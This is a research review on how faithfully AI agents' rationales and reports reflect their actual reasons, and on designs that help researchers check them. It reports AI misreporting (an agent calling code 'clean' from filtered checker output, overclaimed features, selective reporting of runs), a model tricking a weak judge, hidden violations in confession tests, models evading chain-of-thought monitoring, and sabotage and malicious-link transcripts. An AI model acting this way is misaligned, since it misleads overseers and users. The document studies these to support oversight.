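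These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI reports that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests the model may be able to hide only tasks that require little reasoning. METR's argument about difficult tasks may therefore still hold, but its detection rates come from models released by 2025, and newer models may not match them.

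### People misreport their reasons too

People often can't report their reasons accurately, so it may seem unfair to expect AI systems to do so. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it hadn't.

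Like the hint test, this experiment found an influence that people left out of their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them often matched outsiders' guesses. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about why anyone would act that way, without directly observing their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI models and found that the models' own explanations were slightly better than outsiders'.

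Other psychologists disputed how much these experiments showed. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that researchers detect some influences only by comparing groups, while each participant experiences a single condition. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested that shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the earlier ones. If so, the viewing order affected their choice, and they were right to deny that position itself did.

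In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people's reports are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. A chain of thought differs from a rationale in a similar way, although a model's text may not relate to its decisions as a person's speech relates to theirs.

When a colleague explains why she chose a benchmark, she may also leave out the real reason, and researchers accept such explanations anyway. That is a good reason not to reject AI-written rationales merely because they can be unfaithful. But human error doesn't make an agent's rationale any more informative. If the agent will choose a different benchmark when the order of the files changes, its stated reason is a poor guide to its next choice.

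Researchers have more experience with human errors than with model errors. They may know that a colleague tends to favour methods she invented, and discount her reasons accordingly. They have had less time to learn what influences a particular model, and the next version may behave differently. Many agents running on the same model may also share an unmentioned preference, whereas different researchers' preferences may partly cancel out.

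On the other hand, models are much easier to test than people. A researcher can give an agent the same decision 100 times with the benchmarks in a different order each time, but a colleague would remember the earlier attempts. None of the faithfulness studies described here gave people and models the same research decisions and compared their explanations, so it isn't known whose explanations would be more faithful.

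Scientists also have ways to limit the damage when people misreport their reasons. In some fields, researchers register their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Readers can then compare the published analysis with the registered plan, without relying on the researchers' memory of why they chose that analysis.

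## Which forms of rationale leave a researcher better informed?

Giving readers more to check an AI-written account against, or changing how they approach it, might make the account more useful even if the model gets no better at identifying its own reasons. Researchers have proposed or tested several ways to do this, though mostly on tasks other than research.

### Claims tied to the check that supports them

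A report can link every claim to a real action and still mislead, because a link confirms only that the agent took the action, and the action may not establish the claim. In one of the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a formatting checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", one of which ended "No fixes applied", and reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print this line even when it has found problems.

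Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. They apply this to the plugin that hung after passing a 19-millisecond test. In their version, the agent reports that the plugin started with a stand-in for the other software and that startup with the real software "remains to be checked", so the user knows what to try next.

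A report can also be too cautious. Another agent claimed to have added a pop-up label in seven places, but for one of them, a button on a chart, it had added only the supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the finished work. A better correction would keep the claim for the other six places and say that the button has only the supporting code.

Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports change readers' decisions. Fok and Weld's theory suggests they could, since a link to the full result of a check lets the reader verify the claim without repeating the check. But readers may not open the links, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This design also requires more than a formatting change, because an agent that hasn't checked a claim must either run the check or say that it didn't.

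### Assumptions, alternatives and failed attempts

An agent could also list what it assumed, which options it rejected and which attempts failed. The best direct evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested a display of requirements and assumptions. It didn't help people catch more errors and may have made them more confident in the wrong outputs they accepted. The display didn't list rejected options or failed attempts, so how those affect readers remains untested.

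There is indirect evidence that reporting failed attempts helps keep researchers informed. Luo and colleagues' automated auditor caught selective reporting about twice as often when it had the logs, code and paper as when it had the paper alone. But the auditor was a language model reading the full record, and a person reading an agent's own list of failed attempts might do worse.

A count of attempts, such as "12 combinations, of which five improved", takes one line, whereas a description of each attempt could fill a page. The agent needs a rule for what to count. A reasonable rule is to count every run that produced a score the agent could have seen, even if the agent stopped the run early.

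A researcher learns more from when an agent rejected an option than from the reason it gives. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that an agent could easily write a reason for rejecting a benchmark after seeing a poor score on it. If the agent also states whether it rejected the benchmark before or after the run, the researcher can check that against the log.

### Wording that matches measured confidence

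In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, readers' confidence moved closer to the model's when the answer's wording matched the model's confidence. This helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested 19 ways of measuring how confident GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, was in its answers. They asked the model each question 20 times, and the measures included averaging its own confidence ratings and counting how often its answers agreed. On 191 questions from a range of subjects, the best measures scored about 0.80 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

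They also gave the model 306 transcripts and asked whether the AI assistant in each was behaving suspiciously. Every measure scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. In one group of transcripts, which showed agents doing office tasks and sometimes secretly sabotaging them, the model was wrong about 40% of the time but remained highly confident. Rescaling the confidence scores couldn't fix this, because they were about the same for right and wrong answers. For the same reason, matching the wording to the scores wouldn't help a reader choose which answers to doubt.

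Nobody knows whether a model's confidence in its research choices would be as informative as it was on the mixed questions or as uninformative as it was on the transcripts. Measuring it could also take more compute. A short question is easy to ask 20 times, but repeating a decision that depends on three days of work could mean redoing that work each time, unless the software can restart the agent from just before the decision.

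### Evidence for and against each option

An ordinary rationale recommends one option and defends it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the decision to the person. For instance, an agent might tell a researcher who is choosing between two benchmarks that one fits the hypothesis well but its answers may have been in the model's training data, while the other is newer but has only 200 questions.

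Weighing the evidence takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. A research agent makes so many small choices that a researcher could do this for only a few of them.

Two experiments published in 2024 reached different results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false:

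Weight = log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis)]

Suppose 60% of expensive houses have a second bathroom, compared with 20% of other houses. A second bathroom then triples the odds that a house is expensive, so its weight, log 3, is positive. Not having one halves the odds, so its weight is negative. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions, and relied on the AI less, than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than those who saw a recommendation.

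*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the study, 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person. Some participants worked alone, and others had different kinds of help from a simple statistical model.

The experiment used the Brier score, which is the average of (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earned more and 0.64 if not, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

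| Help from the AI | Average Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Its estimate only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Its estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The added time was significant, but the difference in scores was not (*p* = 0.154), so the poor average for evaluative AI isn't good evidence that it did harm. With only four estimates per person, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

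The way participants got the evidence may help explain the disagreement. In Kornowicz's evaluative AI group, they had to click buttons to see it, and only 63% opened all of it in every round. Kornowicz notes that participants in the study by Le and colleagues saw some evidence by default and had a simpler task, with six facts about a house instead of 20 about a person. Kornowicz's participants may also have left some of the thinking to the AI. When describing how they had decided, those who worked alone mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group.

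In both experiments, software calculated the evidence from data. In an AI-written rationale, a language model would write the evidence, and it could make a fluent case for any option, as a researcher in Bansal and colleagues' study did for the LSAT questions. An agent that had already seen the results could also favour one side without stating anything false. Evidence for and against an option therefore seems most useful when each item points to something the reader can check, such as the number of questions in the benchmark.

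### Asking for the reader's judgment first

A designer can leave the rationale as it is and change what the reader does before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion and its explanation, and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

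The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
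| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance (*d* = 0.36) and increased accuracy when the AI was wrong (*d* = 0.66). But people still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%).

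These figures combine the three kinds of forcing, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think first, but it doesn't show that asking for their own answer works better than making them wait.

Participants' dislike of forcing is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. On five-point scales, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). Their ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often were slightly lower, but not significantly. The claim that people least like the designs that help them most rests on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Some of them may have been sceptics who would have checked more with any design.

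The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. For the choice of ingredient alone, the two groups improved by similar amounts.

A researcher could use the same method without new software. Before reading an agent's account, they could write down which benchmarks they would have used and how many runs they would expect. Someone who expected several benchmarks would be more likely to notice that the account mentions only one. This might take a minute or two for an important decision, but nobody could do it for every choice an agent makes, and it would help less in a field the researcher doesn't know.

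### Giving people parts of the problem

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people answer the 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini had been least confident. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Others saw the question divided into smaller parts and answered the parts the model was unsure about. The model then combined all the partial answers into a final one.

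| Help | Accuracy when GPT-5-mini was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when it was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Parts of the problem | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's top two answers helped participants significantly when the model was right (*p* = 0.006) but not when it was wrong (*p* = 0.213). When it was wrong, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13, so a useful benefit is still possible. Participants still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time in those cases. Some also settled on the first suggestion and ignored the second even when it was right.

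Dividing the problem gave no overall gain, with 26.3% accuracy compared with 28.4% for people working alone. It also wasn't a clean test of withholding the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues write in one passage that participants didn't see the model's answers directly, but their interface showed the model's proposed answer to each part, though not an answer to the whole question.

With the method, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on 20 questions that required people to look up facts, a difference of two questions. But the final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini divided this into 10 questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about the tutor's behaviour.

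Whoever divides a problem into parts therefore decides what people will examine. If an agent divides up the question "is this result sound?", it may ask a researcher to check the code and the arithmetic but not how many benchmarks the agent tried. Researchers would be safer writing the questions themselves.

### Checking claims against the log

AI can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a coding agent's report with the log. It identifies the claims it can check, then finds the relevant records for each one and examines them in a way suited to the type of claim. For example, it checks which conditions the agent tested before claiming success, or whether a reported test result came from the right version. It then labels the claim as supported or unsupported and gives the evidence and its reasons.

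They compared FaithDetector with the same model asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both had access to the full report and the earlier records, but not to the user's later complaints. The comparison covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports that people had already checked.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
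| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1 for unsupported claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| F1 for supported claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Most claims were supported, and both methods did well on those, so macro-F1 understates the practical difference. The published rates imply that the reports contained about 480 unsupported claims. FaithDetector missed about 60 of these, while the plain request missed nearly 200.

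One of the claims that only FaithDetector caught was that a web page had "infinite scroll", loading more items as the user scrolled down. The user actually had to click a button to load them. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked for the file, even though the installation normally creates it.

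All 409 reports came from SWE-chat, the collection Yang and colleagues used to develop the system, though they excluded the sessions they had already worked with. The results may not hold for other developers, private code or research reports. The test also left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle, which are probably harder for a detector too. It didn't examine whether warnings from FaithDetector help people make better decisions.

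Checking each claim in a report also can't reveal what the report omits, such as the other 11 runs in the invented case of 12 combinations. Siow and colleagues' detector looks for unreported experiments as well, so it is better suited to that problem.

### A separate report rewarded for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to disclose problems. After the model answers, a "system message" prompts it to write a separate confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

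A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke a rule. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

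OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

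In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to trick the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth was easier than inventing a story that would satisfy the judge. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept, and it is unknown whether the result holds with more training.

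When the model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood the instructions or not noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore a poor way to find errors the agent doesn't know about. They might work better for the flaws that Fei and colleagues found, which agents noted while working but left out of their abstracts. A confession also covers whether the model followed instructions, not why it made a choice. An agent that tried 12 combinations might see nothing to confess unless its instructions required it to report every run.

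Training to confess is one of several ways to make models more honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a set of models that lie. The best methods included further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. Prompting takes almost no effort, so a researcher can always ask an agent directly what it left out. This worked in Lynch and colleagues' simulation.

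### Making the record easier to read

Researchers would depend less on what agents write about their work if the log were easier to read. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that sorts an agent's log into a feed of its actions, a timeline, the files it produced and the commands it ran. The paper compares the display with an existing dashboard for the same agent.

Eight people each examined two records of machine-learning research. In one, an agent trained a model to classify medical images, and in the other, an agent improved the instructions for a model answering medical questions. Participants used a different display for each record and answered 14 or 15 questions about it, such as how long the agent had spent on a step or which files it had made.

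Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the older dashboard (*p* = 0.023). They also answered 93% of questions correctly, compared with 80% (*p* = 0.031), though a single score of 50% with the older dashboard accounts for part of that difference.

Participants were looking up facts, not searching for mistakes, and the quiz questions directed them to the relevant part of the display. A researcher who doesn't suspect a problem has no such guidance. But faster lookups could make more checks worthwhile. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, if one lookup would reveal a mistake that wastes an hour, a 145-second lookup is worth doing when the chance of a mistake is above 4%, and a 90-second lookup when it is above 2.5%.

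### The 12 runs, rewritten

The invented case of the 12 combinations shows what some of these changes would look like in practice. The agent's original summary might read:

> The new training method improves reasoning. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.5% on Benchmark C. I used Benchmark C because it is standard.

A better version would count the attempts, state when the agent chose the benchmark and point to the log entries that support each claim:

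> I ran the new method once with each of three settings on four benchmarks, for 12 runs in total (log entries 14–25). I compared each score with one run of the old method on the same benchmark (entries 10–13). Accuracy rose in five runs and fell in seven, with an average change of +0.4 points (entry 26, which recalculates the scores from the saved answers). The largest gain was on Benchmark C with the second setting, from 61.0% to 64.5% (entry 21). I selected this result after seeing all 12 scores (entry 27). I have not repeated it or tested it on new data.

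From the new version, a reader can now see that five out of 12 is no sign of a general improvement, because accuracy would rise in about half of the combinations by luck even if the method had no effect. The reader can also see that the next step is to test the second setting on new questions of the same kind. In the earlier example of 1,000 methods, only about 19% of the improvements that agents selected from 12 tests were real. If the agents tested those improvements once more and kept only the ones that appeared again, about 79% of those kept would be real.

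The phrase "because it is standard" was removed because the log can't confirm it. The log can show that the agent selected Benchmark C after seeing the scores, but not that it did so because of them. A researcher could test this by swapping the scores between benchmarks and repeating the decision, as Luo and colleagues did, to see whether the agent's choice follows the highest score.

Researchers also can't tell from the better version whether the agent made other runs in an earlier session with a separate log, whether a fifth benchmark would have suited the question better, or whether any of the four benchmarks measures reasoning. The better version is more than four times as long as the original, so a busy researcher may stop after the first sentence, which is a good reason to put the number of combinations there.

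### The designs compared

In the table, "untested" means that no study described here measured the effect on readers. None of the reader experiments in the table asked people to judge an agent's reasons for its research choices, so even the measured effects may not apply to rationales for research decisions.

| Design | Evidence | Effect on error-finding | Effect on confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
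| Claims tied to the check that supports them | Proposal by Yang and colleagues | Untested | Untested | Longer reports and more checks for the agent to run |
| Requirements and assumptions listed | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | No more errors caught | Higher when people accepted wrong outputs | More text to read |
| Rejected options and failed attempts listed | Indirect, from Luo and colleagues' automated auditor | Untested | Untested | A line for a count, much more for full descriptions |
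| Wording matched to measured confidence | Simulation by Steyvers and colleagues | Better discrimination between right and wrong answers | Closer to the model's | Repeated runs to measure confidence, which may be uninformative |
| Evidence for and against several options | Le and colleagues; Kornowicz, 375 people | Mixed: better decisions in one study, no significant change in the other | Untested separately from accuracy | About 10 seconds more per estimate than working alone in one study; slightly more under-reliance in the other |
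| Making people think first | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people, three methods combined | 27% right instead of 8% when the AI was wrong | Untested; no significant change in trust | More effort, and possibly lower accuracy when the AI is right |
| The AI's top two answers | Xu and colleagues, 122 questions | No significant gain when the AI was wrong | Untested | Little extra work, but people often adopt wrong suggestions |
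| Parts of the problem | Xu and colleagues, 122 questions | No significant gain when the AI was wrong | Untested | Time to answer the parts, and the main question may disappear |
| Automatic check of claims (FaithDetector) | Yang and colleagues, 409 reports | Untested on readers; the system found 87% of unsupported claims | Untested | Another model run for each report, and some false alarms |
| Confessions | OpenAI, tests designed to provoke misbehaviour | Untested on readers; the model hid a violation in 4.4% of all cases | Untested | Extra training and a second text to read |
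| Clearer display of the record (AgentGUI) | Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | Untested; lookups were faster and more accurate | Untested | About 90 seconds per lookup |
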